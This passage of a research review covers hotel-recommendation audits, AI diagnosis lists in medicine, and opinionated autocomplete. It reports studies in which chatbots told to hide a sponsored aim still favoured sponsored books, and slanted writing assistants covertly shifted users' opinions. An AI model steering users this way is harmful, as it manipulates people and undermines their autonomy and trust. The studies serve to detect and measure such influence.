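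3. **Log what was dropped and why.** "Over budget" and "fully booked" are easy to check. "Less relevant" can hide anything, so a person should review a sample of those.
4. **Compare the shown set with the pool.** Suppose a fifth of the hotels in the pool pay commission. Over 200 requests, the assistant fills 600 places, so about 120 should go to those hotels. If 190 do, their share is 32%, and chance would rarely move it more than 3 points from 20%. They might simply be better hotels, so rerun the requests with the commissions assigned at random. Any preference that follows the random assignment comes from the commission.
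5. **Look for variants and decoys.** Ask what all three options have in common, and whether the user asked for it. If one option is no better than another on any count and worse on at least one, replace it.
6. **Swap names and descriptions.** Exchange the names of two hotels but leave the facts in place, and run the request again. If the recommendation follows the name, the model is relying on reputation. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) audits product recommendations in a similar way, by swapping real and invented brand names and rewriting the descriptions. Then rewrite all the descriptions to one template and show them to a random half of users. If the favourite's share falls from 60% to 45%, the wording was worth 15 points, with a margin of about 7 if each half has 400 people.
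7. **Offer "none of these" and a way to see more.** When Frederick and colleagues let people at the picnic decline both magazines, 48% did. Without that choice, all of them would have looked like willing subscribers. A high rate of "none of these" for one kind of request is a sign that the set is missing something. But most people never use such buttons, as the experiments on second opinions found, so they can't replace the other checks.

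Step 6 is most useful against a model that is trying to hide its preference. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots told to hide their aim gave fewer flat descriptions of unsponsored books but still wrote 29 more words about sponsored ones.

Users can do something similar by asking for a table, which gives every option the same columns. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a request of about 30 tokens defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The drawback is that a table presents the options as numbers, the format in which decoys work best.

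Salvi and colleagues call for independent audits of the models' behaviour and their system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message. Outsiders rarely have access to those instructions or to the log of dropped options. They can still ask the same question many times and count how often each option appears, which is how *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* measures inclusion. If a hotel is missing from 30 answers in a row, it probably appears in fewer than 10% of all answers to that question. But the count can't show whether the hotel is missing because it is bad, because it is little known or because it pays no commission.

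## Lists of possible diagnoses against a single suggestion

Long before computers suggested diagnoses, doctors listed the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Such a list is called a differential diagnosis. When a 50-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain, the doctor may think first of a heart attack but also consider a tear in the aorta and a blood clot in the lungs. If the man turns out not to have had a heart attack, the doctor already knows what to look for next. The example comes from *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021).

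A list of possible diagnoses guards against premature closure, or settling on one diagnosis before seriously considering others. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) describe how this happens. Doctors think of one or a few explanations within seconds of meeting a patient, and these shape which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. Family doctors may miss a cancer if it isn't among their early ideas.

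A single AI suggestion could make this worse by supplying an early idea that looks authoritative. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. Experts gave up an accurate estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. An AI that lists several diagnoses might avoid this, because the alternatives stay in view. It might help inexperienced doctors most, since they find it hardest to think of possibilities.

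### Radiologists with one answer, five answers or an explanation

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared a list of diagnoses with a single diagnosis. They asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from the quiz's options. One group of 24 had no AI help. The others saw text from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses in order with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

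| | Single answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of the text | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first entry, 80% for the whole list | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
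| Followed GPT-4's first answer when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4's first answer when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

In the last two rows, the ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct. Only the step-by-step reasoning gave a reliable gain over no AI. It also beat the single answer by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. The single answer did 2.5 points better than the list, but the margins of error are far too wide to show a real difference.

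The list added very little that the radiologists could use. The right diagnosis was first in 13 cases, second in 3, and never third, fourth or fifth. A list of two would have included the right diagnosis just as often, with less to read. The earlier calculation that a list needed a selection accuracy of about 94% to match the single answer is based on these figures.

The largest difference between the list and the single answer appeared when GPT-4's first answer was wrong. Radiologists with the list then gave that wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those with a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named conditions look like a complete set, so doctors choose among them and stop thinking of others. They cite older research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a breakdown, as evidence that a longer list creates a stronger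 illusion of completeness. Step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, shows how the model reached its answer, so a radiologist can spot the step that doesn't fit the scan.

The radiologists' own opinions gave no warning of this, because all three groups found the AI about equally helpful.

### How far to trust the result

The case against lists is weaker than those percentages make it seem. Asking GPT-4 for a list changed its answers as well as their layout. Its first answer was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases when it was asked for a list, 5 when asked for a single answer and 4 when asked for step-by-step reasoning. The groups therefore saw different wrong answers, and one or two especially convincing ones could have raised the list group's rate. In 3 of the 7 cases where the list's first answer was wrong, the right diagnosis was second.

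Some of the radiologists would have made the same mistakes without seeing them suggested. The 63% to 80% figures don't account for this. To separate copying from shared error, the researchers would need to know how often unaided radiologists gave the same wrong diagnoses. Shared error can't easily explain the whole gap, though, since it would affect the single-answer group too.

Spitzer and colleagues ran several further analyses, which disagree about the list:

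- **Accounting for whether GPT-4 was right.** The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list, and 1.7 times as high as with the single answer. This puts the list last among the three.
- **Accounting for time and length.** After adjusting for how long the radiologists took, how much they read and how much they wrote, the list group did 4.8 points worse than the group without AI, a significant difference. The single-answer group did 2.1 points better, which could have been chance.
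- **Only cases with matching output.** The researchers also looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three forms or wrong in all three. The list group was right 95.8% of the time, the reasoning group 94.0%, the single-answer group 89.6% and the group without AI 77.6%.
- **Accounting for the radiologists' backgrounds.** With experience, computer skills and similar traits in the calculation, the reported advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the list shrinks to 3.9 points and is no longer significant. But the paper gives identical figures for two different comparisons in this analysis, so some of them may be mislabelled.

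The adjustment for length is the hardest to defend. A list is naturally longer than a single answer, so removing the effect of length removes part of what the experiment set out to measure. The matching cases offer the fairest comparison, since every group had equally good advice, but there were few of them. The percentages fit a set of just eight, and GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them for accuracy to be so high. These cases show that a list does no harm when its first entry is right, but they provide almost no evidence about wrong answers, where the harm seemed to arise.

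The experiment also can't separate the effects of the number of options and the depth of reasoning. The step-by-step text gave one diagnosis with a long argument, while the list gave five diagnoses with a short argument for each. No group saw a list with full reasoning for every entry. A cleaner test of the list would show all participants the same first diagnosis and show half of them four more.

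The study also used an old model, a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, although the radiologists took part in late 2025. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may suit a more accurate model. Doctors would then have fewer wrong first answers to follow, but there would also be fewer cases where the second entry could correct the first. The safest conclusion is that the list didn't help these radiologists more than a single answer did, and it may have helped them less.

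### Ten suggestions or none

Most trials of AI diagnosis lists compare them with no list. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), 22 doctors at a Japanese university hospital read 16 real cases. An AI system had collected and written up each patient's history. Half of the doctors also saw the system's ten most likely diagnoses. Each doctor had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as right if any of them was correct.

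The two groups were almost equally accurate, at 57.4% with the list and 56.3% without. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the right diagnosis in exactly half of them, and the results differed between the two halves.

| Share of cases diagnosed correctly | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| The list contained the right diagnosis | 84% | 73% |
| The list lacked the right diagnosis | 31% | 39% |

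Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only a big overall effect. If both differences are real, the list raises accuracy by 11 points when it contains the right diagnosis and lowers it by 8 when it doesn't, so it breaks even when it contains the right diagnosis 42% of the time (8/19). If it contained the right diagnosis 80% of the time, as in the radiology study, it would raise accuracy by about 7 points. The trial's lists contained it only 50% of the time, which is close to the break-even point, so the trial doesn't show that lists are useless.

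In their follow-up, Harada and colleagues counted how many of the doctors' diagnoses also appeared on the AI's list. The share was 70% for doctors who saw the list and 55% for those who didn't. The researchers conclude that the list changed at least 15% of the doctors' diagnoses. Even when the list lacked the right diagnosis, 56% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw it matched an entry on it.

The list affected the doctors' lower-ranked diagnoses most, raising agreement with the AI by 10 points for their first choices and by 19 points for their third. Both groups wrote about the same number of diagnoses per case, so the AI's entries must have replaced some of the doctors' own ideas. This fits the worry that a list narrows thinking, though a doctor's own third idea may have been no better than the AI's.

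Experience seemed to matter too. Most interns looked at the list right after reading the case, while most senior doctors said they formed their own ideas first. Interns gave only wrong diagnoses from the list in 25% of their cases, compared with 9% for fully trained doctors. Only three interns saw the list, so this is weak evidence at most. The 55% match among doctors who never saw the list is firmer evidence, and it shows how often doctors and an AI reach the same diagnoses independently. Some of the apparent copying in the radiology study was probably this kind of coincidence.

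### Lists that confirm a first impression

A list can also strengthen premature closure when it includes the doctor's own diagnosis. Kourtidis and colleagues observed this in three online experiments with family doctors in England. The doctors read a short case, typed a diagnosis and rated how sure they were. In some cases they then saw a list of possible diagnoses, which the researchers had prepared but presented as the output of a decision aid. Finally, the doctors received more facts about the patient and could change their minds.

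The first experiment used lists of 18 or 23 conditions in alphabetical order. Among 194 doctors, the list made no reliable difference to their certainty or to how often they changed their diagnosis (50% with the list, 47% without). Some doctors found the list long, distracting or confusing.

The second experiment cut the lists to 12 conditions and offered the 248 doctors extra facts designed to favour no particular diagnosis. Doctors with the list rated these facts as slightly more supportive of their first idea (5.8 out of 10, compared with 5.5 without the list), although the researchers had expected them to read the facts more neutrally.

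The researchers suspected that doctors were checking the list for their own answer and taking a match as confirmation. In the third experiment, they removed the most likely diagnosis, which most doctors had typed, and told new participants to "also consider" the rest. Of these participants, 19% changed their diagnosis, compared with 9% of doctors in the second experiment whose own diagnosis was on the list. But 18% of doctors with no list had changed theirs, so the altered list only returned the rate to about what it was without a list.

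The researchers recruited the doctors for the third experiment separately, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Across everyone in the second experiment, the difference between having a list and having none wasn't significant. The extra facts didn't favour any diagnosis, so changing one's mind wasn't necessarily an improvement.

When doctors see suggestions may matter more than what the suggestions contain. In three earlier studies by some of the same researchers, one of which used actors as patients, doctors made better diagnoses when they saw suggestions at the very start of a consultation, before testing any ideas of their own. In the 2022 experiments, the doctors had already committed to a diagnosis in writing. An early list can widen the range of diagnoses doctors consider, but the interns in Japan, who read the list first, seemed the most likely to copy its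 mistakes.

### Getting the right diagnosis onto the list

Two other studies found that AI suggestions do help doctors, and both counted a case as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere among several answers. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a Google research system tuned for diagnostic reasoning. Twenty doctors worked through 302 very difficult published cases, two to each case. Each doctor first wrote a differential diagnosis without help. One doctor in each pair then revised theirs using search engines and medical references, while the other could also question AMIE in a chat window.

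| | Right diagnosis in the first ten | Right diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before any help | 34% | 16% |
| Doctors with search | 44% | 24% |
| Doctors with AMIE and search | 52% | 25% |
| AMIE alone | 59% | 29% |

AMIE helped doctors add the right diagnosis to their lists but barely helped them put it first. With AMIE, doctors gained the right diagnosis in 73 cases and lost it in 11, a net gain of 62. With search, they gained it in 37 and lost it in 12, a net gain of 25. Based on these counts, doctors had listed the right diagnosis in about 31% of cases before using AMIE and 36% before using search, so the first column may understate AMIE's benefit.

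Part of the gain came from longer lists, which have more chances of containing the right diagnosis. Lists averaged 7.6 entries with AMIE, 6.9 with search and 6.4 without help. But a specialist rated the lists made with AMIE as more appropriate on average, so the doctors weren't just adding entries. Doctors using AMIE were still less accurate than AMIE working alone, even though AMIE had read only the text of each case and the doctors could also see the pictures and tables.

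Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) used spoken consultations instead of written cases in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 consultations with simulated patients voiced by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to do. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

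At least one diagnosis was right in 75% of the consultations with the assistant and 65% of those without it. After adjustment for the doctors and the cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's first diagnosis was right in 56% of consultations with the assistant and 51% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

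The trial could measure copying better than the radiology study, because the assistant also ran unseen in the consultations where doctors had no help. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 57% of cases if they could see it and 40% if they couldn't. Most of the agreement therefore came from doctors making the same mistake on their own. The 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is about as large as the difference for right suggestions. By the researchers' counts, doctors agreed with those about 82% of the time when they saw them and 64% when they didn't. The assistant seems to have influenced doctors about equally whether it was right or wrong, and it improved accuracy because it was right more often than wrong.

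The assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, where doctors did 44 points better with it. In the easiest quarter, they did 8 points worse with it. This pattern fits the arithmetic of lists, but the sizes of the effects are unreliable. The researchers defined hard cases as those in which unaided doctors did badly. Some cases therefore count as hard only because those doctors were unlucky, and comparing aided doctors with them overstates the assistant's benefit.

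Other features of the trial may have favoured the assistant. Doctors without it couldn't look anything up, which few would accept in practice. The simulated patients and the assistant both ran on versions of GPT-4o, which may have made the patients easier for the assistant to follow than real people. One author works for the company that sells the assistant.

A correct diagnosis in third place is more useful when the doctor has time to test for it. A family doctor who lists a blood clot third may still order the test that finds it, and Cusacovich and colleagues give this as their reason for counting all three answers. A doctor who has to treat a patient at once will act on the first diagnosis. None of these studies followed patients, so they don't show whether the extra diagnoses led to better care or just to more tests.

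Records from real consultations suggest that doctors use the lower entries. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians saw an AI's differential diagnosis. They chose its first entry in 60.9% of visits, another entry in about 23%, and something not on the list in about 16%. It isn't clear how often they were right to reject the first entry, because the clinician's choice was the standard for comparison.

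### Which trials compare a list with a single answer

The studies answer different questions, and only the radiology trial directly addresses the choice between one suggestion and several.

| Study | What the AI group saw | Comparison | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | One answer, five answers or step-by-step reasoning | Each other, and no AI | One typed diagnosis |
| Harada and colleagues | Ten answers | No list | Any of up to three diagnoses |
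| Kourtidis and colleagues | 11 to 23 prepared suggestions | No list | Certainty and changes of mind |
| McDuff and colleagues | A chat with AMIE, plus search | Search alone | Any of up to ten diagnoses, and the first |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | A live list, with questions to ask | No help of any kind | Any of up to three diagnoses |

The last two trials can't isolate the effect of a list, because doctors could ask AMIE anything and the Madrid assistant also prompted them with questions. A chatbot that named one diagnosis and suggested good questions might have done as well. Rosbach and colleagues tested a single AI estimate against no AI, so their 7% can't be compared with the rates from the list trials.

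The scoring also biases the comparison. A trial that accepts three diagnoses favors an AI that offers several, whereas Spitzer and colleagues asked for only one and so could not give credit for a correct alternative. The single answer might have looked worse if the radiologists had been allowed to name three.

### How good are the lists themselves?

Models seem to be worse at listing possible diagnoses than at naming the final one. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 29 textbook cases to 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each case moved from possible diagnoses to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. The models failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses and, according to HealthDay (2026), less than 40% of those about the final diagnosis.

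Much of that gap comes from the scoring. On the questions about possible diagnoses, the model had to select every condition that applied, and an answer failed if it missed one or included one that didn't apply. If a model judges each of ten conditions correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85 to the tenth power) and fails about 80% of such questions. When the researchers analysed accuracy question by question, accuracy on possible diagnoses was only about 8 points below accuracy on the choice of tests and about 21 points below accuracy on the final diagnosis.

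The model also has less information when it is asked for possible diagnoses, because that question comes before the test results. A final diagnosis comes after the results, which often leave only one candidate. The researchers turned off the models' optional reasoning settings, which might have helped most with an open-ended task.

The remaining gap is still a problem because doctors need AI lists most at the start of a case, when the models have the least information. But a model can fail the question by leaving one minor condition off its list, even if it ranks the patient's actual illness first. A hospital considering such a tool would do better to run the coverage test on its own past cases, cutting off each record at the point where the doctor would see the list.

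## Writing suggestions and users' opinions

An AI's suggested opinion can't be checked by a later test the way a suggested diagnosis can. When a writing assistant offers to finish a sentence about the death penalty, it can change what people write. In several experiments, such suggestions also changed the opinions people reported afterwards.

### How a phrase can change a mind

Suppose a town plans to close its high street to cars, and a resident is writing to the council. She types "Closing the street would" and pauses to think about her mother, who can't walk far. The assistant suggests "bring more customers to local shops".

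Accepting the phrase takes one keypress, which is easier than composing a sentence, so she may make a point she doesn't feel strongly about. If she deletes it, she may still write about shops and forget to mention her mother. Once she has argued for the closure, she may come to believe in it. Psychologists have several explanations for this change in belief. People may infer their opinions from their own behaviour, change their minds to remove a mismatch with what they have written, or more easily recall the arguments they have just used.

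Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, studied how writers judge and incorporate suggestions. Fourteen amateur writers in India each reviewed two films while thinking aloud, the second time with suggestions from the language model GPT-2. The researchers trained one version of the model on favourable reviews and another on unfavourable ones, so some writers received suggestions that clashed with their rating of the film. Writers judged suggestions by several criteria and took parts of them even when they disagreed with the whole. For example, someone who disliked a film might reject a sentence praising the lead actor but go on to discuss the acting. The suggestions also distracted writers and changed their plans. Everyone wrote the review without suggestions first, so practice may account for some of the differences between the two reviews.

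### An assistant that takes sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested how AI writing suggestions affect opinions, using 1,506 Americans. Each wrote at least five sentences in reply to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a GPT-3 assistant with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested about two sentences, which the writer could accept word by word.

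Other people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Both assistants moved the posts towards their own side by d = 0.5 (the same measure of difference between groups as in the studies of choice overload). In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinion the other way by about as much (d = 0.19). Assistance alone can't explain these results, since the two groups had the same tool and moved in opposite directions.

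The posts shifted more than the survey answers did. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but readers of the posts would probably have overestimated how much the writers had changed their minds. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies this kind of distortion, where AI help changes how readers see writers and their opinions.

Saving effort explains part of the change in the posts. The shift was about twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes, but it also appeared in the slower group. People wrote 63% of the sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant wrote only 11.5% in full.

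Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Of those who shared its view, 10% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Only about a fifth of those who disagreed thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to see what was possible, and a topic on which few people have fixed views. They asked people to recall their earlier views only after the writing, and the assistant seems to have slightly shifted even those memories.

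### Ideas that outlast the suggestion

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the assistant's opinions influenced writers. They interviewed 19 new participants who had written with a similar assistant, replaying each session on screen and asking what the writer had been thinking. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so that part of their evidence comes from the same data and does not replicate the experiment.

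The interviewees usually started with their own ideas, but the suggestions arrived before they had finished thinking. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, and it was easy to agree. One man had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another writer came to trust the assistant enough to accept suggestions without reading them to the end. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes spent their next sentences arguing against it.

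The session records fit these accounts. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% faster. Suggestions were on their screens for roughly 110 seconds. If the people writing alone had been shown suggestions when they paused, the suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds, so the assistant's users probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so evaluating them.

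The researchers sorted the text into 20 topics. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 4 times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times counting only the words they typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the influence of the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever people had typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have received suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives firmer evidence. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about keeping in touch with friends and family.

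### Warnings and other topics

A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and five co-authors, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested topics on which people are more likely to have settled opinions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions afterwards were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so new information can't fully explain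 the shift.

The second experiment involved 1,097 people and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand, which fixed the main weakness of the 2023 study. People who used a slanted assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone didn't move.

The researchers warned some participants about the slant before the writing task and told others right after it. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers had expected the warnings to help because warnings have worked against misinformation. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each suggestion. Or the warnings may have failed because they told people an argument was one-sided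 without giving them the other side.

It isn't known how long these shifts last or whether they build up with repeated use. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" and worries about what happens when many people use the same model. A shift of only a few points in the same direction among millions of people could decide a close vote.

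### Would several suggestions weaken the pull?

The assistant in the 2023 experiment showed one suggestion at a time. Writers could ask for another, but it came from the same slanted model. Neither that experiment nor the two Dolan describes compared one suggestion with several, or several suggestions favoring one side with a mixture. Bhat and colleagues recommend offering alternatives and showing how each would change the surrounding text, so that a single polished sentence no longer looks like the obvious way to continue, but they didn't test this. The evidence is therefore indirect, and the effect of showing several suggestions probably depends on whether they share a slant.

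Several suggestions from one slanted model would usually share its slant. Jakesch and colleagues found that 86% of their assistant's complete sentences supported the intended side, 8% were balanced and 6% were neither. At those rates, three independently drawn suggestions would all support the intended side 64% of the time. At least one of the three would fall into the last group only 17% of the time, and some suggestions in that group would be off the subject.

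Drawing the suggestions from different companies' models may not help much either. *IssueBench* (2025) measures how models lean on political issues, using about 2.5 million prompts that combine 212 issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates based on real requests for writing help. All the models tested had very similar biases on the vast majority of issues.

Several suggestions with the same slant could influence a writer's opinions more than a single suggestion. In the email experiment by Buschek and colleagues, people took more of their words from the software when it showed three phrases than when it showed one. More suggestions also take longer to read, which leaves less time for the writer's own ideas. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier work in which suggestions about a paragraph long influenced people's opinions more than shorter ones, so three full drafts may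 be riskier than three phrases.

Mixed sets of suggestions have better support, but it comes from studies of reading. Alternating the search results for two candidates removed the effect of a biased ranking, and conflicting passages made people more likely to keep their own answer. A writer shown a mixed set still has to choose a suggestion and then argue for it. In the 2023 experiment, people accepted more suggestions when the assistant shared their view. Shown both sides, people would probably pick the one they already favoured, and writing it out might strengthen their opinion. A mixed set could therefore stop an assistant from moving everyone in one direction, but it could also make each person more certain of their own view.

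Seeing more suggestions doesn't necessarily lead users to express more points of view. *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025) compared "single" and "multi" versions of AI-written exchanges about a research paper with no exchanges. Over two weeks, readers with either version expressed more distinct viewpoints in their answers than readers without exchanges, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. The researchers counted viewpoints, not changes of opinion, so the result only hints at how multiple suggestions might affect users' opinions.

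Another design has writers choose a position before they see any suggested text. Bastola, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-based Smart Reply (LSR)*, built a workplace chat tool that offers three kinds of reply, such as agreeing or disagreeing. The user picks one, and ChatGPT writes the message. In a study with 15 people, the tool reduced their workload. It handled tasks such as rescheduling meetings, and the researchers didn't measure opinions. On contested subjects, the advantage of this design is that people decide where they stand before they read anything persuasive. But the model still supplies the reasons, so the resident with the elderly mother might find that her letter opposes the closure on grounds she had never considered.

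A direct test of whether a menu weakens the influence of suggestions on users' opinions would compare people who had seen one slanted suggestion, three with the same slant, or three with mixed slants. Asking users whether a menu makes them feel more in control wouldn't be enough. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees already felt in control, because they could reject or edit anything, and some still changed direction. If one suggestion shifts opinion by d = 0.2 and a set of three halves that, the test would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference of 0.1. With 500 in each group, roughly the size of the 2023 experiment, the smallest difference researchers could reliably detect is about 0.18, nearly the whole assumed effect of one suggestion.

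### Making writers give a reason

A rule about how people choose might make them judge suggestions more carefully, even if extra options don't. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four flawed, as instructed. The flaws were an invented theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. Every student saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

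The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group could accept all the suggestions at once, reject them all or choose some, much as commercial chatbots allow. The second had to accept or reject each suggestion separately. The third had to do the same and write a brief reason each time.

| | All at once | One by one | One by one, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 65 | 64 |
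| Accepted all eight suggestions | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | – | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | – | 65% | 41% |

The first group has no figures in the last two rows because a technical error stopped students who wanted only some of the suggestions from selecting more than one.

Having students decide on each suggestion separately made almost no difference to how many accepted them all. Students in the second group who accepted them all took a median of 53 seconds, or under seven seconds per suggestion. Requiring students to give a reason reduced their acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points without making them reject more of the sound ones. The share who accepted every suggestion also fell, from 31% to 16%, but this could have been chance (p = 0.07).

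Students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding". Among those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned a factual error in it. Another 18 objected solely because it contradicted their hypothesis or was unrelated to it. They made the right decision, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a real theory that challenged their argument.

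Tao and colleagues can't say whether the result came from the reasons or from the extra time. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspicious, although they would then probably have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. The researchers didn't grade the revised proposals, so they don't know whether the writing improved.

The value of the rule depends on how often suggestions are flawed. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about 2 minutes to 5. With four flawed suggestions in eight, the 24-point drop means each student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion and spent three more minutes. If only a tenth of suggestions were flawed, avoiding one would take about 15 extra minutes. That could be worth it for a thesis, but few people would put up with it for an email. Asking for reasons only when a suggestion adds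 a claim or a source, and not when it moves a comma, would reduce the extra time.

The experiment measured whether students caught mistakes, but a slanted suggestion may not contain any. Someone asked to justify accepting a sentence in favour of fracking can truthfully answer that it makes a good point. She has then written a second argument for the assistant's side, and this kind of behaviour seems to change people's minds. On contested subjects, it might be better to ask what someone on the other side would say, but no one in these experiments was asked this.

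## Whether several AI ideas keep people's work varied

Even an assistant with no slant can make people's work more alike if it suggests the same ideas to everyone. Showing each person several ideas may not prevent this, because a set of ideas can help one person explore and still leave a group with less variety than if everyone had thought alone. *Echoes in AI* (2025) summarises a study in which people who had help from a language model each produced ideas as varied as anyone else's, but their ideas were significantly less varied across the group.

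### No idea, one idea or up to five

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, varied how many AI ideas writers could get. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote alone. Others could get a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales, without knowing that some writers had used AI. The novelty score averaged ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered whether the story suited its readers and could become a published book.

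| | No AI idea | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Writers who asked for an idea | – | 82% | 95% |
| Novelty, compared with no AI idea | – | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, compared with no AI idea | – | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (out of 100) | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 |

Writers wrote better stories when they had access to more AI ideas, although the largest gain was less than half a point on the nine-point scale. Usefulness was reliably higher when they could request up to five ideas than when they could request only one. Writers who could have five asked for 2.55 on average, and only a quarter took all five, so the benefit came mostly from a second or third idea.

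Writers who did poorly on a short creativity test gained the most. When they could get up to five AI ideas, their stories scored about 11% higher on both novelty and usefulness. This put them level with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

The last row of the table uses embeddings to measure how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. Stories people wrote alone spanned only 8 points on this scale, so the rise in similarity is larger than it looks. The published standard errors imply that it is about half the typical spread among stories (d of roughly 0.5). Offering five ideas instead of one didn't prevent the rise, since the difference between the two conditions is well within the margin of error.

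Doshi and Hauser compare writing with AI ideas to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the AI, but if they all do, readers get a narrower range of stories.

### Essays, toys and favourite celebrities

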